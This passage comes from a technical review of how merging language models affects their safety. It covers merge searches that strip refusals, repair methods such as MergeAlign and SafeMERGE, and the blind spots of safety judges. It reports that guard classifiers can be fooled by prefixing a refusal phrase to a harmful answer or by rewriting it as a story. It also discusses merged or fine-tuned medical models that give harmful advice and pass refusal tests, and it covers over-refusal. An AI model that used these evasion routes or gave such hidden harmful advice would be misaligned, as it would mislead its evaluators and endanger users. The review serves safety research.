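When the search used only domain questions, both three-parent merges were about 16 points less safe than their least safe parent. The TIES and DARE-TIES merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH were three to four points less safe than MAmmoTH, a gap that sampling error could partly explain. The merges of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM were much safer than OpenBioLLM, so searching without safety questions doesn't always produce a merge less safe than every parent.

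The unsafe merges showed these losses without being especially skilled. The TIES merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH answered 52.0% of the science and mathematics questions correctly, compared with 53.1% for MAmmoTH. The three-parent TIES merge scored a point below the best parent on each of its two reasoning tests. The search had rewarded merges for reproducing the experts' text, which was a poor guide to accuracy.

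How can a merge end up so much less safe than all of its parents? One possibility is that the search chose mixing weights that add up to more than 1. Each expert's task vector here is its own changes to the pretrained Mistral, $e_i$, minus the chat model's, $c$, so the merge's total change from the pretrained model is

$$c + \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i - c) = \Big(1 - \sum_i \lambda_i\Big)c + \sum_i \lambda_i e_i$$

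The chat model's training disappears from the merge if the two experts' weights sum to 1, and is included in reverse if they sum to 2, including whatever taught the model to refuse. In the Japanese experiment by Akiba and colleagues, the three weights added up to nearly 2.

Hammoud and colleagues don't report the weights that their searches chose, and TIES and DARE-TIES don't follow this formula exactly. Still, the study's other results are consistent with it. SLERP merges stay on an arc between the parents, and none of the searched SLERP merges fell below its less safe parent. Hammoud and colleagues also tested LM-Cocktail, a quicker method that bases each parent's weight on that parent's score on sample questions and makes the weights sum to 1. Its three-parent merge was 62.3% safe, only slightly below MAmmoTH. Publishing the chosen weights, or repeating the search with their sum capped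 at 1, would settle the question.

The choice of domain questions also had a large effect on safety. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the generated biology questions with real ones from existing tests, the safe-answer rate of the TIES merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM rose from 79.8% to 89.7%, and its accuracy rose by 0.6 points. Neither set was meant to test safety. A change this large is what one would expect of a trait that the score does not constrain.

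### Adding safety to the score

For the second version, Hammoud and colleagues asked an uncensored model to write unsafe questions and gave each question to all the parents. Llama Guard 2 identified the refusals, and the researchers picked one at random as the target answer. They then combined the two kinds of question in one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{merge}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D_r}\big[-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(f_{\text{merge}}(q), a)\big]$$

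Here $D_r$ is the set of safety or expert questions $q$ with target answers $a$, $f_{\text{merge}}$ is the merged model, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the merged model gives the target answer a high probability. The search maximises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{merge}}$ because of the minus sign, although $\mathcal{L}$ usually denotes a loss, which is minimised. The factor $\alpha$ sets the weight of the domain questions.

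The safety questions raised the safe-answer rate in every case, by 27 points or more in the three-parent merges. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose. For the TIES merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH, it rose from 52.0% to 54.2%, higher than either parent's. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that the extra data steadied the search. The target refusals probably came mostly from the chat model, so the safety questions may also have kept the merge close to that model and away from settings that damaged both safety and skill.

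They tested the balance factor $\alpha$ on the TIES merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM. Results changed little for $\alpha$ up to 0.5, and accuracy remained competitive even at 0, where only the safety questions counted. They chose 0.3, which gave 96.0% safe answers and 73.6% accuracy. At 1, safe answers fell to 88.9% and accuracy was 73.4%, so extra weight on the domain questions reduced safety without improving accuracy.

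The length of the search mattered less. After 50, 100, 200 and 300 steps, the safe-answer rates were 95.7%, 96.0%, 97.3% and 96.3%, and the accuracies were 73.2%, 73.6%, 72.2% and 72.8%. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that longer searches improve safety but reduce accuracy. The trend is weak, since the 300-step search produced a less safe and more accurate model than the 200-step search. With 200, 500 and 1,000 questions of each kind, the safe-answer rates were 95.6%, 93.0% and 96.0%, which suggests that differences of a point or two between searches are mostly noise.

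A safety term doesn't guarantee a safe merge. The merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH still lost about half of the safety difference between their parents. A weighted sum allows this, because a large enough gain on the domain questions can outweigh a loss on the safety questions. A developer who can't accept that trade could set a minimum safety score and discard every candidate below it.

### What newer search methods measure

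Most later work makes the search cheaper or more effective at improving skills. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, reduced the cost of scoring 50-fold by testing each merge on about 2% of the questions and estimating the rest. They describe each model by a vector of abilities $\gamma$, and assume that the merge's vector is a weighted sum of its parents' vectors. The probability of a correct answer to question $i$ is then

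$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-a_i^{\top}\sum_k \lambda_k \gamma_k + b_i\big)}$$

where $a_i$ describes the abilities the question needs and $b_i$ its difficulty. If the $\lambda_k$ sum to 1, this is the rule of averaging log-odds, applied to each question separately. Estimates based on this assumption had smaller errors than standard ones across five tests of ordinary skills. That gives the log-odds rule some support, though Mencattini and colleagues fit the $\lambda_k$ to the merge's own answers instead of using its actual mixing weights. They also say that abilities can interact nonlinearly when merging does damage, and that the assumption suits merges that improve on their parents.

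Their searches scored mathematics and general science questions in several languages. The closest to a safety test was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and they used it only to check the estimates. The same shortcut would be risky for refusals. Two per cent of the 1,733 BeaverTails prompts is about 35, and a merge that answers 2% of harmful requests has about an even chance of answering none of them. The estimates for the untested questions would not help much either, because if the fitted $\lambda_k$ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, each estimate falls between the parents' own rates and can't reveal a merge that is less safe than all of them.

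Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) released Mergenetic, a software library that combines 19 evolutionary algorithms with six merging methods. Users can define their own scores or choose from more than 8,000 existing tasks and metrics, so adding a safety score would take little work. The paper's two demonstrations score merges only on science and mathematics questions.

Abrantes and colleagues changed the scoring to keep the pool of candidate merges varied. For each question, models in the pool share a fixed reward in proportion to their scores, so a model that is alone in answering a question correctly keeps the whole reward. This could protect refusals if the test included harmful requests, because the only model left in the pool that refused one would earn a large reward. But their language-model search scored models on school mathematics and online shopping tasks, so refusing harmful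 requests earned no reward.

*Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also applied search to larger models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, using 14 numbers to control each merge. The 27B model answered 86.9% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, compared with 85.5% and 86.2% for its parents. Of the nine tests reported for this model, the closest to safety is again TruthfulQA, on which the merge scored 77.8% and its parents 77.2% and 77.5%. The search also uses estimates of how important each part of the network is, based partly on 123 sample prompts. The prompts cover reasoning, code, logic, Korean, English and everyday conversation, but have no category for harmful requests. A part of the network that matters mainly for refusals could therefore look unimportant.

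Kim and colleagues also used merged models as parents of further merges, reaching a third generation at the 4B size. If one generation loses some of its refusals, the next starts from the weakened model, so losses too small to notice in one merge could add up over several.

Multi-objective search keeps the scores separate instead of adding them. One merge dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of merges that no other merge dominates, and a developer can use it to see how much accuracy they would lose for each gain in safety. Song and Zheng recommend this approach for balancing safety with reasoning.

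Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, applied automatic search with safety as an explicit objective. Their system evolves small networks that set the mixing weights of several LoRA adapters separately for each prompt and layer, so it isn't strictly a merge. On one task, the search scored helpfulness and safety separately and produced a Pareto front, from which users choose a balance between the two. When asked how to hack a computer network, the system gave practical advice if users put all the weight on helpfulness. With equal weights it refused and suggested legitimate resources, and with all the weight on safety it only refused.

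Kong and colleagues warn that anyone who has the adapters and the front can easily pick an unsafe balance. They also say that the safety of the adapters limits how safe any point on the front can be. For ordinary merges this is only a rule of thumb, since one pair of Llama 3.1 8B experts produced a merge safer than either expert.

### What a safety term cannot protect

A safety term protects only the behaviour that its questions test. Hammoud and colleagues discarded any unsafe question that none of the parents refused, so the search did not reward merges for refusing requests that all the parents would answer. The instructions for writing the questions listed 14 topics, from animal abuse to terrorism, which match the harm categories in BeaverTails, the source of their final test. Llama Guard 2 selected the target refusals and also graded the final answers. The merges may therefore be less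 safe on other kinds of requests, such as adversarial prompts, than their scores suggest. A search that rewards refusals can also favour a merge that refuses too much, unless it also scores answers to harmless questions.

When a search picks the highest-scoring of many merges, that score tends to overstate how safe the merge is. Suppose 100 merges would each answer safely 90% of the time, and the search tests each one on 200 requests. If the errors were independent, the top score would be about 95% by luck alone. Kong and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing new prompts for every generation, so a weak candidate is unlikely to survive many rounds. They note that their guarantee covers only prompts like those used in the search, and recommend testing the chosen system again before using it in a new field.

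The domain questions can even lead the search to select harmful merges. Hammoud and colleagues used each expert's own answers as the targets, which is reasonable if the expert's only fault is that it is bad at refusing harmful requests. But if one parent is a medical model that has learned to give bad advice, like those in the experiments on emergent misalignment, it would write bad answers to ordinary medical questions, and the search would favour merges that reproduce them. A safety term made of obviously harmful requests would not correct this, because it would leave out ordinary questions such as a patient asking about the right dose.

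## Merging with an aligned model to restore safety

Developers can also use merging to repair a model. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data often weakens its refusals. Merging the fine-tuned model with the original chat model, which the developer usually still has, might restore them without further training. The log-odds rule gives some reason to expect this to work, because a chat model that almost never complies with harmful requests has more influence on an average than a fine-tune that complies occasionally.

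### Averaging a fine-tune with the original chat model

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested the simplest version. They fine-tuned a chat model with LoRA and merged the result with the original by linear interpolation. Unlike a search with a safety term, this method needs no safety data. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the fine-tuned model and kept the merge with the best task score on validation data, without considering safety. They repeated this for three chat models and four tasks, with three training runs for each combination.

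The table shows some of the harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and the inherited shares calculated from those rates. The last column gives the task score before and after merging. For medicine and tool use, this score measures the answers' similarity to reference answers, so it doesn't show whether medical advice is correct.

| Model and task | Chat model | Fine-tune | Merge | Inherited share | Task score |
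|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, medicine | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.08 | 0.571 → 0.574 |
| Llama 3 8B, code | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0.29 | 74.2% → 75.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 0.46 | 67.8% → 69.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, tool use | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.55 | 0.899 → 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 9.1% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 0.37 | 65.9% → 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, code | 0.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 0.53 | 52.6% → 53.0% |

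The merged model scored higher on the task than the fine-tuned model in nine of the 12 combinations and lost at most 0.003 in the other three. Safety improved much less evenly. Merging removed nearly all of the harm that fine-tuning had added to the Llama medical model, but about half of a much smaller increase in the Llama tool-use model.

The mixing weights probably explain some of this variation, but the paper's results table doesn't list them. When Farn and colleagues repaired the Llama medical model with SLERP instead of linear interpolation, the merge still answered 24.3% of the harmful instructions. The two methods give nearly the same model for light fine-tunes at the same weight, so the two merges probably had different weights. If the log-odds of answering change linearly with the fine-tune's weight, the linear merge's rate of 4.1% corresponds to a weight of about 0.3, and the SLERP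 merge's 24.3% to about 0.8. The SLERP merge's task score was only 0.005 higher, so choosing the weight by task score alone can leave most of the safety damage unrepaired for a negligible improvement on the task.

### Adding the whole alignment vector

An average shrinks the chat model's safety training as well as the fine-tune's skill. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, avoid this by keeping both at full strength. Their method, MergeAlign, starts from the pretrained model and adds the task vectors of a domain expert and a chat model:

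$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{domain}} + \tau_{\text{chat}}$$

They applied it to medical and financial experts built on the pretrained Llama 3 8B, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the aligned parent. The table shows the medical results. The two safety tests use prompts from BeaverTails and an older set of red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

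| Model | Medical score | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.1 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Medical expert | 61.4 | 32.2% | 70.3% |
| Medical expert after preference training | 59.8 | 18.5% | 54.2% |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

MergeAlign made the medical expert about as safe as the chat model, with almost no loss of medical skill. In finance, it cut harmful answers on BeaverTails from 20.3% to 0.3%, while the domain score fell from 74.5 to 74.1. Preference training methods such as DPO helped much less. Thakkar and colleagues mostly trained LoRA adapters for this comparison. Training all the weights of the medical expert lowered its BeaverTails rate to 10.5%, still far above MergeAlign's.

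The log-odds rule fits this result well. For a sum of two full task vectors, it predicts log-odds of $z_{\text{domain}} + z_{\text{chat}} - z_{\text{base}}$. The medical expert was about as unsafe as the pretrained model, so adding its task vector to the chat model should hardly change how often the chat model complies with harmful requests. The rule predicts about 0.8% harmful answers on each test, close to the measured 0.3% and 1.7%. The medical expert had never been trained to refuse, and MergeAlign added that training from the chat model. If the expert had instead been trained to comply, its log-odds would be much higher than the pretrained model's, and the rule would predict a less safe merged model.

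Both vectors worked best at a weight of 1. The method also worked on a coding expert based on Qwen2.5 7B. On a Qwen mathematics expert, it damaged both safety and mathematical skill, and randomly dropping half of each vector's changes before merging only partly helped. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the model's weights.

### Repairing selected layers

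Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, change only part of the fine-tune. Their method works on LoRA adapters and has four steps:

1. Train a second adapter on the same chat model, using harmful requests paired with safe answers. They tried between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest result.
2. For each weight matrix with an adapter, subtract the pretrained weights from the chat model's weights. The difference $V$ represents what alignment training changed.
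3. Compare the fine-tune's change $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ with its image under a matrix built from $V$:

$$\rho = \cos\big(\Delta W_{\text{ft}},\; C\,\Delta W_{\text{ft}}\big), \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\|V\|_F}$$

4. If $\rho$ is below a threshold (about 0.7), replace the change with $\alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{ft}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$. Otherwise leave it alone.

The fine-tune's weight $\alpha$ was 0.7 or 0.8 in the best settings. The table shows harmful-response rates on DirectHarm, a set of plain harmful requests, after fine-tuning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with GSM8K accuracy in brackets. The "mixed data" column shows models whose mathematics training data also included 2,500 safety examples.

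| Chat model | Original | Fine-tune | Whole-model merge | Mixed data | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% (23%) | 27.8% (27%) | 9.5% (26%) | 7.5% (26%) | 7.5% (27%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% (74%) | 28.3% (78%) | 13.5% (77%) | 12.5% (77%) | 8.8% (79%) |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% (58%) | 25.3% (70%) | 17.4% (69%) | 13.7% (73%) | 8.2% (73%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% (55%) | 22.1% (77%) | 17.7% (66%) | 12.5% (78%) | 10.1% (78%) |

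Three of the four repaired models were safer than the chat models they started from, which is possible because the safe adapter had received extra safety training. The whole-model merge, a rerun of Farn and colleagues' approach, restored less safety and removed about half of Qwen2.5's new mathematical skill. Djuhera and colleagues used a weighting factor of 0.5 for this merge, but their printed formula adds half of the chat model's weights to the full weights of the fine-tuned model, which would make every weight about 50% too large. They may have written the formula loosely, but it leaves some doubt about what they ran.

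The cosine test also gives the same score to a change that undoes alignment training as to one that reinforces it, because reversing the sign of $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ reverses $C\,\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ too and leaves $\rho$ the same. The test detects changes that lie largely outside the main directions of alignment training, which is only indirect evidence of harm. Choosing layers with this test still worked better than choosing them by the distance between the weights, which cut Llama 3.1's accuracy from 78% to 42%.

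DARE performed about as well as linear merging, but most of the models merged with TIES behaved roughly as they had before fine-tuning. The TIES-merged Llama 3.1 answered 12.9% of the harmful requests and solved 74% of the mathematics problems, much like the original chat model.

### Keeping the parents' changes apart

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, blame unsafe merges on experts that change the same weights, which the paper calls "neurons". Their method first scores each weight by its effect on the loss for a task, in both the pretrained model and the fine-tune:

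$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\theta \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)\big|$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying weight by weight. The method keeps only the changes to weights that score highly in both models. If the same weight is important to two or more parents, the method discards all their changes to it, so that weight returns to its pretrained value. It then adds the remaining changes to the pretrained model.

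The table shows harmful-response rates on HarmBench. The figures in brackets are GSM8K accuracy for the mathematics merges and the share of programming problems solved for the coding merge.

| Parents | Chat model | Expert | LED merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 21.5% (81%) | 42.0% (79%) | 21.0% (50%) |
| Llama 3 8B, code | 21.5% (4%) | 61.3% (43%) | 14.8% (38%) |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 54.8% (50%) | 46.0% (75%) | 16.0% (50%) |
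| WizardLM 13B, mathematics | 28.3% (52%) | 45.8% (64%) | 13.8% (44%) |

All four merges gave fewer harmful answers than either parent, though the Llama mathematics merge did so only narrowly. That merge also scored about 30 points lower in mathematics than both parents, and the Mistral mathematics merge lost the expert's entire advantage over the chat model. The paper's abstract says the method preserves 95% of utility and cites a GSM8K score of 52.4% as an example. That score came from a three-parent merge whose mathematics expert scored 79.0%, so the merge kept only two-thirds of the expert's score.

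Discarding the contested changes accounts for both the gain in safety and the loss of skill. Without that step, the Mistral merge solved 73% of the mathematics problems and answered 63% of the harmful requests. With it, the merge solved 50% of the problems and answered 16% of the requests. A model can give fewer harmful answers because it refuses more often or because it has become worse at following instructions, and these scores don't separate the two. The coding merge is the most convincing success, since it kept most of the expert's skill. But Model Stock, a simpler averaging rule that needs no gradients, did nearly as well, with 17.3% harmful answers and 39% of the programming problems solved.

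### Removing the unsafe part of a task vector

Ma and colleagues, the group that merged chat models with uncensored ones, filter the incoming task vector instead of bringing in more of an aligned parent. Researchers dispute whether safety has a subspace of its own, but this group estimates one from an abliterated model. Their method, SubSafe-Merge, removes the part of each task vector that lies in it:

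$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(I-P)\,\tau_i$$

$P$ projects onto the subspace, layer by layer, and $\lambda_i$ is the mixing weight of the added parent. This projection repaired the merge of Qwen2.5 7B with an abliterated parent. With abliterated parents at the same weight of 0.6, it also lowered the harmful-response rate from 31% to 18% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 59% to 48% on Mistral 7B. All three results are close to the chat models' rates. GSM8K accuracy stayed within two points of the unfiltered merge's.

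The projection appeared to restore safety fully in the abliterated models without reducing their abilities, but this test was too easy. About 99% of the squared length of each abliterated task vector lay inside the subspace, so the projection removed almost all of the vector and left a model very close to the original chat model. The abliterated models also had no new skill to lose. A more useful test would need a parent that has gained a skill and lost its refusals. The method did little for parents whose unsafe changes lay mostly outside the subspace. It barely helped with Orion, and the rate for the merge with the Alpaca fine-tune went from 28% to 29%.

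Ma and colleagues also report a tie with SafeMERGE on Qwen, with 18.2% for their method and 16.5% for SafeMERGE. Their version of SafeMERGE deletes a layer's change if its overlap with the safety subspace is high, whereas the published method, by Djuhera and colleagues, blends in a safe adapter if the similarity is low. The tie is therefore little evidence about the published method.

### How little of the aligned parent is enough

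In several of these repairs, safety prevailed even though the unsafe parent had most of the weight. Thakkar and colleagues report SLERP merges of the medical expert at fixed weights, and Djuhera and colleagues give enough detail to calculate the fine-tune's average weight across the adapter matrices. For example, in the Llama 3.1 repair, the safe adapter had a weight of 0.2 in 29 of 64 matrices and zero in the rest, for an average of about 0.09.

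| Merge | Unsafe parent's weight | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|
| SLERP, Llama 3 8B and medical expert | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| SLERP, Llama 3 8B and medical expert | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| SafeMERGE, Qwen2 7B, mathematics | about 0.82 | 0.08 |
| SafeMERGE, Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | about 0.91 | 0.11 |
| SafeMERGE, Llama 2 7B, mathematics | about 0.91 | 0.23 |

In the SLERP merges, giving the safe parent 30% of the weight closed 72% of the safety gap. Averaging log-odds predicts 33% harmful answers at that weight, but the measured rate was 21%. The corresponding finance merges showed a weaker effect, closing nearly half of the gap at both weights, but the paper gives two conflicting scores (82.8% and 92.4% safe) for what seems to be the same finance merge.

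The SafeMERGE shares are much lower than one would expect from the weights alone. One reason may be that Djuhera and colleagues didn't match the lengths of the two adapters, so a small weight on the safe adapter could still produce a large change. They also chose their settings using the same harmful requests they used for the final scores, but when they repeated the search on Llama 3.1 with separate requests, they got similar results.

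Merges with uncensored models were less successful at restoring safety. An uncensored Qwen2.5 7B with a weight of 0.6 had an inherited share of 0.67. The chat model in that merge already answered about 20% of the harmful requests, while Llama 3 8B Instruct answered about 1% in the medical tests. The safest parents therefore seem to restore safety best, as the log-odds rule predicts, though differences in the tests and the unsafe parents also contribute to the contrast.

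### Merging models or mixing their data

A developer who still has the training data can add safety examples to it instead of merging afterwards. In the GSM8K results from Djuhera and colleagues, training on this mixed data beat the whole-model merge on both safety and mathematics for all four chat models. SafeMERGE matched or beat mixed-data training on safety and scored slightly higher on mathematics. Both methods used examples from the same public safety collection, so merging didn't remove the need for safety data. The practical advantage of merging is that one safe adapter can repair many fine-tunes of the same chat model.

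Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, made a broader comparison of two ways to build one model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Using ten preference datasets covering these goals, they either trained a single model on a mixture of the data or trained five separate models and merged them. Their own merging rule, RESM, breaks each task vector into components, gives less weight to those it treats as noise, and keeps a different number of components in each layer.

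RESM's average percentage gain across the three goals was 15.0% on Llama 3 8B and 3.4% on Mistral 7B, compared with 10.2% and 1.5% for the best data mixture. Plain weight averaging did worse than the best mixture on both models, gaining 7.4% and 0.04%, so the advantage comes from particular merging rules rather than merging in general.

The harmlessness score combines two test scores that can move in opposite directions. Salad-Bench measures safety on harmful requests, and OR-Bench measures whether a model avoids refusing harmless ones. Higher scores are better on both.

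| Model | Llama, Salad-Bench | Llama, OR-Bench | Mistral, Salad-Bench | Mistral, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

On Llama, RESM scored higher on harmlessness only because it refused fewer harmless requests. It was slightly less safe on harmful requests than the data mixture and the original model. On Mistral, it was better on both tests. The study supports merging as a way to balance refusals but gives mixed evidence that merging makes a model safer than training on the same data would.

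### Refusals can return while a bad disposition stays

Restoring safety by merging requires a sufficiently safe aligned model that shares an architecture and an ancestor with the model being repaired. Thakkar and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B Instruct as the aligned parent in their main experiments, and they say weaker parents need testing. Djuhera and colleagues warn that some chat models, such as Mistral 7B Instruct, aren't reliably safe. SubSafe-Merge could reduce the Mistral merge's rate of answering harmful requests only to that of its chat model, which was 48%.

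The repair experiments also used models that had become worse at refusing or had never learned to refuse, and tested them mostly on direct harmful requests. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmless data, and say it remains open whether their method works for datasets with harmful content. The medical and financial expert models in MergeAlign were also built for ordinary purposes. None of these results shows what merging does to a parent model that has learned to give malicious advice.

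The methods that best preserve a fine-tuned model's skill may be the worst at removing harmful behavior it learned along with that skill. Averaging a misaligned adapter with its chat model shrinks the harmful changes. In the dilution experiments, mixing in 40% of a benign adapter still left over a third of a medical model's narrow misalignment, although 10% of a retrieval adapter removed both narrow and broad misalignment. MergeAlign doesn't shrink the domain vector at all, and SafeMERGE keeps at least 70% of the fine-tune's change in every matrix. If a medical model had learned to recommend dangerous doses, either method could restore its refusals of obviously harmful requests but leave much of the bad advice intact. Those refusals wouldn't protect a patient who asked an ordinary question about a prescription, because the model would have no reason to refuse it.

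## What safety tests of a merged model miss

A low harmful-response rate usually means a model refuses harmful requests. It can also mean that the model refuses nearly everything, that merging has damaged it too badly to write a useful answer, or that the judge has mislabelled harmful answers as safe. Even an accurate score covers only the kinds of prompts in the test, which are unlikely to include a hidden trigger.

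### How often judges are wrong

Ma and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if both HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3 did. To check this rule, they labelled 100 answers by hand, 41 of them harmful, and reported Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The pair of judges scored 0.66, HarmBench's classifier alone 0.78 and Llama Guard alone 0.42.

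Requiring both judges to agree was therefore less accurate than using the better judge alone. The rule reduces false alarms, but a harmful answer passes as safe if either judge misses it. The 84% agreement and κ of 0.66 imply that the pair missed 10 to 13 of the 41 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 3 to 6 of the 59 harmless ones. The pair therefore missed about a quarter to a third of the harmful answers, although Ma and colleagues call the undercount slight.

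On another sample, the two judges ranked in the opposite order. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful. HarmBench's classifier judged 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 judged 92% correctly, which correspond to κ values of 0.66 and 0.84. Both samples are small, but a reversal this large suggests that a judge's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a new merge.

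Adding judges doesn't help much if they rarely agree. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three language models to label about 280,000 answers from 15 tests of safety and ability. All three agreed on only about 22% of the labels, and pairs agreed on 36% to 53%. A single strong judge can do much better. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Anthropic's Claude and a human annotator judged whether 185 answers were unsafe, with an agreement of κ = 0.86.

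### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Some judge errors do little harm to comparisons between a merge and its parents. If a judge misses a share $m$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, a model with a true harmful-response rate $h$ gets a measured rate of

$$\hat{h} = f + (1 - m - f)\,h$$

When $m$ and $f$ are the same for every model, they cancel out of the inherited share. For example, Ma and colleagues measured harmful-response rates of 20% for Qwen2.5 7B, 61% for its uncensored version and 47% for merges that weighted the uncensored version at 0.6. If the pair of judges missed 12 of the 41 harmful answers in the hand-labelled sample and wrongly flagged 4 of the 59 harmless ones, the true rates would be about 20%, 84% and 63%. The merges would be more dangerous than they looked, but their inherited share would still be 0.67.

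The errors don't cancel if merging changes how often the judge is wrong. For example, the apparent safety gain from merging in a mathematics model came largely from fewer false alarms on copyright requests. Writing style can also change the judge's error rates. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the answers in their sample as stories, which left the human labels unchanged. The share of harmful answers that HarmBench's classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%, while its false alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%. With these error rates, a model that truly answers 40% of harmful requests would score 48% in its usual style and 34% when it writes stories. A merge with a fiction-writing model could therefore appear safer without refusing any more requests.

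Safety tests can also miss answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studied guard models, classifiers trained to detect harmful text. Putting a refusal phrase in front of an otherwise unchanged harmful answer often changed the guard's verdict to harmless. WildGuard recognised only 67.4% of the harmful answers without an added phrase, and at least one of three refusal phrases changed its verdict to harmless on 37.7% of the harmful answers. Unrelated sentences changed the verdict on only 0.7%. The likely cause is WildGuard's training data, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled harmless.

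Llama Guard 3 showed the same weakness, and smaller guards were generally more affected than larger ones. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording also misled most of the general-purpose models it tested as judges, and that judges that agreed more with humans weren't necessarily more resistant. This matters for merging because averaging a parent that refuses with one that complies could plausibly produce answers that apologise first and then help.

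Judges can also flag safe answers as unsafe. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take spoken input, a judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. All 43 wrongly flagged answers began with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. Researchers therefore need to know how their own judge treats answers that combine a refusal with other content before they can tell whether its errors raise or lower a merged model's score.

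### Keyword lists and model judges

Keyword scoring is repeatable and takes little compute, but it handles mixed answers badly. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that keyword rules overcounted refusals because they included helpful answers that contained disclaimers. Small open judge models tended to undercount refusals because they missed indirect ones. The human labels in that comparison covered only ten prompts. A phrase detector in *Single Canonical Prompts* labelled less than 1% of answers unsafe, and it missed most of the unsafe answers and most of the softly worded refusals.

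The two methods can also give opposite results on a broken model, because keyword scoring counts gibberish as harmful and a harmfulness classifier counts it as safe. A large difference between their results is therefore an easily checked sign that someone should read the answers.

A model judge shouldn't come from the same family as the model it grades. In the abliteration study, SmolLM2 and GLM-4 each labelled nearly all of their own family's answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that a stronger outside judge labelled as compliance. A merged model therefore needs a judge from outside the family its parents share. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used judges from two different families for this reason.

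### Refusing everything and losing the skill

Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested several models on 340 safe prompts and a set of unsafe ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 3.9% of the safe prompts and 81.3% of the unsafe ones, one of the lower rates on the unsafe set. Qwen2-VL had the highest refusal rate on both sets, refusing 90.9% of the unsafe prompts.

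A merge can move along this trade-off without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When researchers merged the grading and refusing versions of Gemma, the DARE-TIES merge's refusal rate on harmful requests was four points higher than the linear merge's, but its answer rate on harmless requests was eight points lower. It was therefore slightly worse at distinguishing the two, despite its better safety score. XSTest, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* uses, measures this ability more directly by pairing safe and unsafe prompts with similar structures.

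Lost skill is harder to detect because a merge can lose one skill and keep another. Ma and colleagues report a capability score beside every safety score, and their benchmark is designed to compare safety only among models of similar ability. But they measured ability in these merges mainly with school mathematics. A merge could still do mathematics but lose the ability to write long instructions or explain chemistry. Its harmful answers would then become useless even though it refused no more often. A better check would use harmless requests that need the same skills, such as instructions for a safe laboratory procedure.

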